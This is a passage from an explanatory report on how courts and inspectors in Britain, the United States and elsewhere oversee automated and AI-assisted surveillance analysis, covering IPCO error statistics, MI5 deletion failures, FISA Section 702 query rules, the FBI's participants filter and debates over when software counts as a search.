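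Both increases may therefore be good news. They also show that the figures depend on how errors are found, because MI5 found more by checking written reasons, which an automated match does not have. The published tables classify errors by the power used, such as interception or bulk datasets, and do not show how many came from automated analysis. IPCO used to count "systems" errors separately. It recorded 13 at MI5 in 2019, and 13 at GCHQ in 2020, falling to one in 2022. Since 2023 it has counted them under the power concerned, which makes machine faults harder to track from year to year.

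The figures also do not give an error rate for bulk powers. For ordinary requests for communications data, the report compares 1,730 errors with 345,567 authorisations, a rate of 0.5%. Judicial Commissioners approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered in 2024, but a single warrant may cover millions of messages, so dividing errors by warrants would be meaningless. A useful rate would need the number of selections or flags, which the report does not publish.

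In 2024, a telecoms operator's software was retrieving records wrongly, which affected every police force to some degree. IPCO was concerned about the scale, but its role was limited because the operator had made the mistake, so it was not a relevant error. IPCO investigated far enough to satisfy the Commissioner that nobody had suffered harm, and approved a safer way of requesting data until the operator repaired the fault. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* had still included technical errors in such companies' disclosure systems among potentially serious ones. IPCO now sends summaries of operators' errors to the data protection regulator, which can take action.

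### How IPCO inspects AI

During 2024 IPCO worked out which uses of AI fall within its remit. The remit covers tools that help officials apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or manage how long they keep data and who receives it. A system counts as AI if, for example, it operates autonomously, adapts to new information or generates text, images or predictions. Features inside commercial software count too. Inspectors now use this framework to identify cases to examine, and ask in particular whether AI makes surveillance faster, wider or more intrusive.

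This is a sensible start, but the 2024 report contains no test results for any AI system. A definition based on technology could also divert attention from simpler tools. Nothing in the published account of the port stops suggests that GCHQ's method used AI.

A panel of six experts, chaired in 2024 by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, gives IPCO technical help. Panel members joined inspections at all three agencies that year. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and must cover oversight of some 600 public authorities. IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

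Inspectors also depend on agencies to hand over records and know where their data is. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the government released them only in September 2024. GCHQ has lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other portable devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. Inspectors cannot confirm that an agency has deleted the data on a device it cannot find. GCHQ told Martin that the problem was its record-keeping and that it had since acted on IPCO's recommendations.

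### Appeals from a secret tribunal

Amnesty's case showed that the tribunal can check an agency's records and order it to destroy data. Until recently, it was unclear whether a court could correct the tribunal's errors.

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 provided that no court could question the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's decisions, including decisions about its own jurisdiction. Privacy International sought judicial review after the tribunal ruled that a minister could authorise GCHQ to hack a whole class of devices under one warrant. In May 2019 the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still review the tribunal's decisions for errors of law. The majority thought that parliament would have to use much clearer words to let a tribunal decide the law without supervision by the courts. The dissenting judges were more willing to accept that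 parliament had meant to keep secret cases within a specialist body.

The High Court ruled on the hacking question in January 2021. It held that a warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 must itself make clear which property officers may interfere with, and cannot leave this to GCHQ's judgement. The ruling does not apply to the bulk powers in the 2016 Act, which parliament deliberately made broad. But it would be relevant if an agency used a model to choose targets under a warrant that is supposed to name them, because the person who signed the warrant would not have chosen them.

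Since the end of 2018, people have also been able to appeal the tribunal's decisions on a point of law. The appeal must raise an important point of principle or practice, or there must be another compelling reason for a court to hear it. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Palmer v. National Crime Agency*, a case about the hacking of the EncroChat phone network. It found no arguable error of law and accepted that the tribunal was entitled to rely on the agency's evidence that the network was used almost exclusively by criminals.

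Neither route lets a court simply decide whether a machine was right. A claimant must identify a legal mistake, which is difficult when the tribunal has told them in a standard letter that it made "no determination" in their favour. The appeal is more useful when the tribunal has published its reasoning about a whole system.

### Data that MI5 failed to delete

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's January 2023 judgment in *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* concerned computer systems in which MI5 stored and analysed data it had obtained under warrants and other authorisations. The law required MI5 to review the data and destroy whatever it no longer needed. Under the codes on interception, agencies should set a time limit for keeping each kind of bulk data, normally no more than two years, and should as far as possible have software delete the data automatically.

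MI5 admitted that it had failed to comply with these duties between 2016 and 2019. It had known since late 2015 that it might be in breach, and since May 2016 that the risk was very high. It accepted that it should have reported the failure in 2016, but the Commissioner heard nothing until 21 February 2019.

The parties still disagreed about when the failures had begun, whether MI5 had also neglected its controls on access, copying and lawyers' communications, and how much the Home Office had known. The judges could compare how the systems worked with what the law required, much as Judge Walton had done with the NSA's alert list. None of the disputed issues required them to establish that an official had decided to keep a particular file too long.

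The case also involved recorded human decisions. The Home Secretary had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 would handle the data lawfully. The claimants relied on a long-standing rule that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and argued that successive ministers had failed to make proper enquiries. The tribunal declared that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014, and that from December 2016 the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully by approving warrants without adequate enquiries, but it did not quash the warrants.

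Claimants can challenge a minister's decision to approve a warrant without asking whether deletion works, even though the failure to delete data is not itself a decision. The same argument could apply to machine errors if a minister approves a warrant without asking how often a model is wrong. MI5's own documents contained warnings that the Home Office should have followed up, so the argument would be weaker if nobody had raised doubts about the model.

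The delay in reporting is more worrying. Oversight depended on self-reporting, and it did not reveal the failures until almost three years after MI5 knew it was probably in breach. Courts face the same risk when they rely on an agency's evidence. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes a separate investigation, which in July 2026 found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct in the case of an informant known as Agent X. The High Court and the tribunal had received false evidence in that case. Software was not the deciding issue, but a tribunal that wants to know how a secret model works will usually have to rely on the same agency's witnesses.

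### Inspectors in New Zealand, the Netherlands and Canada

In March 2024, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, reported that the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency, had hosted a foreign partner's equipment from 2013 to 2020. The partner could use the system, together with other intelligence, to support military action. The bureau had little control over the system and had not told its minister about it. It had also kept poor records of how the partner used the system, and could not be sure that every request complied with New Zealand law or the agreement between the two agencies.

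Horsley could read the bureau's files and question its staff, but the equipment had stopped working before he reported on it, so he could not observe it in use. His legal right to see records did not help where the bureau had made none. The case is relevant to automated analysis because agencies often use tools from foreign partners or private companies, and an inspector with full access to the agency may still be unable to see the code or logs that explain an error.

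The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) has direct access to the data that the country's two intelligence services process, so its technical staff can check descriptions of the systems against the systems themselves. Dutch law defines automated data analysis to include comparing datasets, searching with a profile and looking for patterns. The services may not take measures against someone based solely on the result of such analysis. They need a minister's permission and an independent board's approval to analyse intercepted metadata in order to identify people.

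The committee's progress reviews between 2018 and 2020 examined whether the services had turned these rules into working controls. A recurring difficulty was what counted as automated analysis. If the definition includes any computer search that combines two lists, staff may need permission for routine work, but if it includes only complex models, a simple search that identifies thousands of people may escape approval. The Dutch experience suggests that a statutory definition helps inspectors, but that they will still spend a good deal of time arguing about it.

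In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is studying AI across the government's security work instead of waiting for an error. By law it can see any information the departments hold, apart from cabinet confidences. It told ministers that for this review it might ask for documents, interviews and access to technical systems. It can therefore compare how different agencies define and supervise AI, which an inquiry into one incident could not do. But it can only make recommendations, and a broad survey of policies may reveal little about the accuracy of any one model unless reviewers also test that model.

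### Whether machines reduce intrusion

The agencies argue that better automation protects privacy because analysts then read fewer innocent people's messages. In the earlier example, the stricter settings support this argument by cutting the number of irrelevant messages that analysts would open from 9,999 to about 1,000. The law provides for this possible benefit by requiring IPCO's expert panel to advise on techniques that reduce interference with privacy.

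The gain depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. Analysts who could previously open 10,899 flagged messages would now have 1,800 to open for every 10 million scanned, so the agency could use the spare capacity to scan 60 million. Analysts would then open about 6,000 irrelevant messages, still fewer than before, but the software would have scanned six times as many people's messages. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight the law gives to scanning.

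Inspection by a person is only one of six factors in the 2023 framework by Janjeva and colleagues. Under that framework, the agency here would get credit for opening fewer messages, but would also have to consider the larger dataset, the reliability of the results and how long the system keeps them. The framework does not specify how to weigh the factors against each other, so two reviewers could use it and reach opposite conclusions.

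After publishing the framework, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied public attitudes. Its 2025 study surveyed 3,554 British adults and convened a panel of 33 people to discuss the questions at greater length. Participants broadly supported the agencies' use of data, even sensitive data, but were warier of tools that predict what someone will do, and valued human involvement. But more human checking usually means that more strangers read people's messages. The study is evidence of what people find acceptable, but it cannot establish whether a particular system is proportionate. Participants were also judging descriptions of how tools might be used, rather than software that had flagged them.

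Anderson, who had examined the bulk powers in 2016, reviewed the Act again in 2023. He recommended lighter controls for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted this data to train their models. Parliament adopted this recommendation in 2024. He also thought that changes in technology, including AI, would probably require a completely new statute for the 2030s.

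Privacy International wants stronger safeguards sooner, and a ban on some uses of AI, especially for automated decisions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns more generally that the present patchwork of AI laws and regulators will leave some people without redress. The agencies could reply that a ban on relying on machines would force analysts to open more private messages. That is a fair objection to requiring a person to read everything, but not to testing models or recording why an agency uses them.

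The port stops show why the choice of remedy matters. A ban on wholly automated decisions would probably not have helped the five travellers, because officers carried out each stop. Testing GCHQ's method on ordinary users of the unusual application might have helped, although the testers would have had to think of including that application.

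## 2023–2026: American rulings on which machine steps must be justified and recorded

In Britain, someone must give reasons when an agency selects a message for a person to examine. American law similarly requires analysts to be able to justify each query, meaning each use of a term to retrieve communications that an agency has already collected. Since 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009 and its bundled messages in 2011, has had to decide which machine steps count as queries. Software can repeat a step that is not a query millions of times without anyone giving a reason.

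### What the law requires of a query

American agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year without individual warrants (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, NPR). Many of these people write to Americans, so the agencies also hold a large store of Americans' messages. The court's yearly review now covers separate procedures for querying that store, according to an ODNI booklet on the programme.

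The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve stored communications or data about them. Every query must aim to find foreign intelligence and be designed to avoid retrieving more than necessary, and the person running it must have specific facts suggesting that it will succeed. The FBI could once also search purely for evidence of a crime, but since 2024 it may do so only if someone's life or safety is at risk, or to meet its duties in litigation.

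Agencies must also record each query term that identifies an American (legally a "US person", mainly a citizen or permanent resident). Congress added this duty in 2018. According to Lawfare, the first procedures written under it did not require staff to document why a query about an American was justified, and the records would not have shown whether a term belonged to an American. The FBI fought the recording duty and lost on appeal in 2019. In April 2024 Congress tightened the rules for the FBI again, and the Justice Department must now audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days.

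This system now works reasonably well for names that people type. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (18 March 2025) reports 4,732 audits under the new law, of which 31 (0.66%) found a query that should not have been run. Reviews of FBI field divisions found problems with 0.9% of 19,364 queries, down from 4.2% in a round the court described a year earlier.

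However, the new audits cover queries that the person who ran them had marked as concerning an American or someone presumed to be American. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 such queries, and 56 others that staff had wrongly marked as not concerning an American. The audits can miss queries that are marked wrongly and searches that the software does not log as queries.

### Processing without a query

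In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve a new definition of "processing" and to exempt processing from the rules on queries. ODNI's plain-language version defines processing as converting information into an intelligible form or organising it, for example by labelling or indexing it, before an analyst runs a query. Under this proposal, if the NSA held the e-mail from Marseille to Karachi, software could label it "procurement" without anyone having to explain why.

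The government argued that a query requires a person who intends to retrieve something and can then look at it, so a program that sorts messages in the background is not running queries. Some exemption makes practical sense, because software may have to look up every address in every message to build an index. If each lookup were a query, an index of a million addresses would need a million written justifications before analysts could lawfully run a query.

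The adviser the court appointed to argue the other side disputed the government's reading. The statute's wording gives the objection some support, because it refers to using terms to retrieve data and mentions neither intent nor a human reader. If the rules applied only when both were present, an agency could avoid them by letting software retrieve the data and then act on the result.

On 11 April 2023 the court approved the exemption, finding it consistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. But it considered that a machine's "affirmative use" of the data matters as well as human inspection, even if nobody has looked at the data. The court gave the example of the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft. A program that used intercepted messages to add someone to that list would do far more than organise the messages, and the person would be barred from boarding even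 if no official had read them.

This is a better line than one drawn at human inspection, because it depends on what the software does with the data. But it leaves many intermediate cases unclear. For example, a label that raises the scores of the sender's later messages affects who reads them but does not bar the sender from anything. This could count as organising, since the scores put messages in order, or as use, since the software has drawn a conclusion from one message and applied it to others.

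The following April the court considered a new CIA tool, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes as intended to help staff review large volumes of data. According to ODNI, the court concluded that the tool allows more efficient processing without involving a query. The court also found that the CIA was likely to use it lawfully. This moved the exemption closer to the point where people read messages, because a review tool helps someone who is already looking rather than preparing data for a later search, as indexing does. If such a tool shows an officer 40 of 10,000 messages, its design largely determines what she learns.

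### A menu that ran searches

The opposite turned out to be true of the FBI's "Advanced Filter Function," part of a system staff used to read communications collected under the surveillance statute. A user picked a case file, or an account the FBI was monitoring, from a menu or with a search bar. The system then listed the "participants" who had communicated with the target and, at least in the menu version, how often each appeared in the results. Selecting a participant brought up that person's communications.

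Suppose a surveillance target in Istanbul had exchanged messages with 60 people, including an accountant in Ohio. An agent who typed her address into an ordinary search box had to justify the query and record that it concerned an American, but an agent who clicked her name in a list of the target's contacts saw much the same messages without doing either.

Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that wants such searches to require a warrant. In September the court mentioned the filter in a footnote, noted that the government was still evaluating it, and ordered further reports on whether the filter ran queries.

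The department's lawyers concluded in February 2025 that the filter did more than narrow the results of an earlier, justified query about the target. When a user selected participants, the system searched the raw data again with their accounts as query terms. If it had only narrowed the earlier results, it might have been equivalent to sorting an inbox by sender, which rearranges messages already on the screen and which few people would call a new search.

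The lawyers then tried to find out whether those queries had met the legal standard, but told the court that they did not have the historical data to check and were asking the FBI what records might exist. The FBI switched the filter off at their direction and promised to tell the court how it would comply with the rules before using the filter again.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described all this in about a page of its March 2025 opinion but still approved the agencies' procedures for another year. The court has to judge whether the agencies are likely to follow the procedures overall, and it had good audit results for typed queries but none for the filter. It might have been more cautious about combining the two in one judgment, because an audit cannot detect violations in searches that nobody recorded.

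The filter differs from most machine steps in this history because a person made a choice about an individual. The agent saw the accountant's name and clicked on it. The software didn't record the choice because its designers had treated the click as navigation.

The FBI did not count searches through the filter while it was running, which also affects the published totals. The number of FBI queries about Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Part of that increase could come from agents typing names that they had previously clicked on, but nobody can now work out how much.

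### Marks, lists and deletions

The same opinion described other problems that involved less human choice. The FBI had standing alerts that automatically marked stored items. Running these alerts may have involved queries, but the more serious problem was that the FBI's deletion software could later treat any marking as evidence that someone had reviewed the item. Reviewed items qualify for a longer retention period, so an item could qualify even if only software had marked it.

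One example was an alert called "Mark Empty Products", which was meant to help staff manage their work by marking items with nothing in them. It sometimes marked e-mails that had no text but did have a sender, recipients and other header information. It also wrongly marked some chats as empty after providers changed their formats. The FBI turned the alert off in October 2024 but could not establish how much information it had kept too long, because it could not distinguish markings made by an alert from those made by a person.

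The court thought the intrusion was probably slight, since items marked as empty would contain little. That seems right for this alert. The same fault in an alert that marked "suspicious" items would have been much harder to excuse, and just as hard to trace. A simple remedy is for the system to record which employee or program version made each mark.

One NSA system let analysts query Section 702 data with identifiers that the agency was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on spying abroad. Nobody confirmed that each query met the Section 702 standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does, so a reason that justified monitoring a phone number under the order might not justify searching Section 702 data for it.

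The government replied that internal policies made the two standards match in practice, and that suspending the automated searches would seriously damage the NSA's reporting. The court found that the information it had received did not fully support the first point, and ordered a fuller explanation. The government was in effect asking to justify a long list of searches once, through policy. This can work if the policy is as narrow as the statute, and it would save analysts from typing the same justification repeatedly. But the policy then becomes the decision under review, so the court was right to insist on seeing it.

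A coding error had affected far more data than any of these. A software update in November 2020 stopped the FBI's system from automatically deleting e-mails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept about 72.4 million items too long, some collected under Section 702 and others under ordinary surveillance orders. Its staff opened 130,514 items after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. The court did not need to decide whether any of this was a query, because the FBI had kept the items past the time limit set by the procedures.

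Software also delayed reports that the court relies on to learn of the NSA's mistakes. The NSA must report within five business days when it learns that a target is in the United States or is an American. After it began moving to a new reporting system in August 2024, late reports rose from 63 in one quarter to 889 in the next. The government did not think the change had caused any wrongful collection.

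| Machine step | Is it a query? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing or labelling messages before a search | No | 2023 ruling |
| The CIA's tool for reviewing large volumes of data | No | 2024 ruling |
| Acting on data without a human reader, as with the no-fly list | It is not exempt as processing | 2023 ruling |
| The FBI's menu of participants | Yes | Justice Department's conclusion, reported to the court in 2025 |
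| The FBI's automatic alerts | Possibly | 2024 and 2025 opinions |
| Searching with a list approved under another power | Yes, and the justification is in dispute | 2025 opinion |

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The court considered filters again a year later, in an opinion that is still secret. The public knows about it from leaks, officials' talking points and members of Congress. According to The American Prospect (2026), the *New York Times* revealed on 9 April that the judge had renewed the programme on 17 March but objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts "process messages", and ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools".

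VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) summarises later reporting by WIRED. The court reportedly found that using the tools to narrow intercepted data down to an American's messages amounts to searching for that American. The tools had let analysts do this without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The Brennan Center for Justice adds that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA all had such tools. If these accounts are accurate, the problem extended beyond one badly designed menu at the FBI, and the court, which had earlier only noted a fault, was now ordering agencies to change their software.

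The reports do not settle how the ruling fits with the exemption for processing. One plausible reading of the two rulings is that software may label an American's messages before anyone searches, but an analyst who uses the label to retrieve those messages is running a query. That rule would be sensible, but it would also give agencies some incentive to label everything, because a label would place no burden on an agency until somebody used it.

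The Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit its tools, according to a *Times* report retold by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Meanwhile, the FBI has switched a rebuilt version of its participants filter back on. In material circulated during the debate in Congress, Senator Ron Wyden's office complained that the administration was considering an appeal instead of fixing "major compliance problems". Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has also warned for some time about a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702. Some reports confused that interpretation with the ruling, but Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) established from its sources that his warning concerns a different classified opinion.

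Government fact sheets from the month of the ruling give the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches about Americans and omit the court's findings. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general had put the rate at 98.6% and could not conclude that the FBI's problems with queries were "entirely in the past".

Such a compliance rate covers only the searches that an auditor can find. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency logs 5,000 queries, of which 4,945 comply, and that its staff run another 2,000 through a filter that logs nothing. The official rate would be 98.9%, but the true rate could be anything from 71%, if none of the unlogged searches complied, to 99%, if all of them did. A careful audit of the 5,000 logged queries would not narrow that range.

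The law requires the government to declassify significant opinions of the court, and officials had said they review them for release within 180 days. For this opinion, that period ended on 13 September 2026. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for it by 15 May, but the administration ignored the request, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden). In July, Todd Blanche, now attorney general, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify it on time. It was still unreleased on 24 September, when Baratta (2026) wrote about the delay in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

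Two senators then demanded an explanation by 6 November. The privacy organisation EPIC requested the opinion in October and, after receiving no answer, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 24 November. Until the opinion is released, engineers outside the agencies cannot tell which designs the court rejected, and judges in other cases cannot use its reasoning.

### Whether software can intrude when nobody is looking

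Behind these rulings is an older disagreement about whether a machine can invade anyone's privacy on its own. European courts have mostly answered that it can, treating even an unseen scan as an interference that the state must justify. American lawyers are more divided, partly because the constitution bans unreasonable "searches" and nobody agrees on when a computer has carried one out. (Whether something is a query is a separate question about the statute, but the arguments overlap.)

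In one example, an FBI analyst with access to Section 702 data asks a language model who is organising a march past a foreign embassy in Washington. The model finds 200 passages that resemble the question, reads them, follows up a few leads and names Dana Reyes, a student in Baltimore, as the probable organiser. She had e-mailed a cousin abroad, who is a surveillance target, about hiring loudspeakers. The analyst never typed her name because he did not know it.

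In *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005), the law professor Orin Kerr argued that a search of data occurs when information from it is exposed to a person, for example on a screen, and not when a computer copies or processes it. By that test, the search happened when Dana's name appeared, not when the model processed the 200 passages.

This test makes clear when the law applies, and it matches a common intuition that being read by a stranger is worse than being indexed by a program. It also avoids treating every computer that handles a file as having searched it. But machine-written summaries are as awkward for this test as for the British definition of examination. If the system had put Dana on a list for questioning at the airport without showing anyone her messages, the test would apply only when an officer read the list, or perhaps not at all.

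A note in the *Texas Law Review* (2026) proposes a test of "observability". If that means asking whether a person could call up what the software has found, whether or not anyone has, it applies at an earlier stage than Kerr's test. If the model prepares a list of likely organisers every night while the analyst is on holiday, the list would count as an intrusion, because someone could call up Dana's name even though nobody has seen it. But an analyst could in principle call up any of the underlying messages too, so unless the test separates new conclusions from stored data, the whole archive could count as an intrusion, which is roughly where the European courts started.

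In July 2026, Faiza Patel, a civil liberties lawyer, raised the more practical objection that language models can find people without anyone typing a name, and that they leave an incomplete record. The record of American query terms would contain nothing about Dana, because the words "organising" and "march" do not identify her, so an auditor who sampled that record would never find this search. The log might include the question and the answer but omit which messages the model read, which ones it skipped and why it selected her.

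Part of that gap is due to engineering. A system can log every search a model runs and every passage it retrieves, and there is no technical reason to delete those logs. It is much harder to record why the model chose Dana over the other people in the 200 passages. The model can write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer.

The filter affair also weakens the idea that a query requires someone to type a name. The FBI's software supplied the participant's account as the query term after a user clicked on a list. A model often works in a similar way. After finding Dana's name in one message, it may search the archive for "Dana Reyes" to confirm a tentative identification. That search literally uses a term to retrieve an American's communications, and it seems odd that it should need no justification because a program chose the term. The government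 could reply that the analyst did not intend to search for her, but he did intend to find out who she was.

| What the software does | Kerr's test | The surveillance court's 2023 line | What a log could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexes all the messages overnight | No search | Processing | The index version and the time |
| Reads 200 passages to answer the question | No search | Unclear | The question and the passages |
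| Shows the analyst Dana's name | Search | Probably a query | The answer, but not a reliable reason for it |
| Adds Dana to an airport list unseen | No search until somebody observes something | Affirmative use, so not exempt | The entry and what triggered it |

None of the tests deals well with timing. An FBI employee has to justify a query about an American, and get it approved, before running it. Here, nobody can tell that an American is involved until the model has run the search. The system could withhold the name, tell the analyst that the answer identifies an American, and release the name only after someone has written a justification. French law does something similar when an algorithm flags an unidentified phone. The justification would probably fail here, because the identity of a lawful march's organiser is not foreign intelligence merely because her cousin is a target. The analyst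 would then never learn her name, though the model would already have read her e-mail.

### Who can bring a challenge

Dana herself could do very little, because she would not know about the search and would struggle to prove standing under the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling. Section 702 cases mostly reach ordinary courts through criminal defendants who have received a notice.

Agron Hasbajrami's case has done the most to clarify the law on queries. Federal agents arrested Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, at an airport in 2011 on his way to Turkey, and he pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism. The government did not tell him until 2014 that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The court let him withdraw his plea. He later pleaded guilty again but kept the right to challenge the surveillance on appeal.

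In December 2019 a federal appeals court held in Hasbajrami's case that the government could lawfully collect an American's messages without a warrant while targeting a foreigner, but that searching the stored messages for that American was a separate event that also had to be reasonable. The judges drew on the rule for mobile phones, which police may take from a suspect on arrest but generally need a warrant to search. They could not rule on the queries in this case because they did not know what queries had been run, so they sent it back to the trial court to find out.

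The trial judge's decision became public in January 2025. She held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by running queries about Hasbajrami without a warrant. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules then in force, so his conviction stood. Her ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines the decision as part of the broader question of whether such queries need a warrant.

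The surveillance court, by contrast, assesses the constitutionality of queries as part of the programme as a whole, and does not ask whether each query about an American falls within an exception to the warrant requirement. This is workable for a court that approves procedures once a year and never meets the person concerned. The approach can also be demanding. In February 2025 the court rejected the querying and other privacy rules for a new category of surveillance aimed at drug trafficking, partly because they gave staff too little guidance on when information about an American was necessary. But when the typical query is reasonable, a review of the whole programme can easily miss an unreasonable one.

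In 2019 the appeals court sent Hasbajrami's case back to establish which queries the government had run. If an agent had found him by clicking on a list, there might have been nothing to establish. The ruling is therefore of limited use for challenging machine steps, because the right it gives people depends on a log, and the Justice Department could not find the log for the FBI's filter.

Outside advisers are the nearest thing the government has to an opponent in the surveillance court. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, notes in a 2026 staff report that these advisers must now take part in every yearly review of Section 702. They can question how a tool works before the court approves it, but they have no client who can tell them that a match was wrong.

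Congress could not agree on reforms to Section 702. It voted on 30 April for a 45-day extension, as The Intercept (2026) reported, and then let the statute expire on 12 June 2026. Surveillance has continued because the law allows collection until the court's latest yearly approval ends on 17 March 2027, and companies must still hand over data. McDaniel found that some lawmakers feared companies would go to court rather than comply, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

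The secret ruling that faulted the filters also keeps the programme running. The querying procedures approved with it still apply, and Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) points out that the yearly review can expose compliance gaps and force agencies to change their rules. By 25 November Congress had not restored the statute, although intelligence officials wanted it restored by the end of the year. If Congress has not acted by 17 March, the court will have no power to approve another year of collection, and the agencies will have no renewal that requires them to explain how their tools work.
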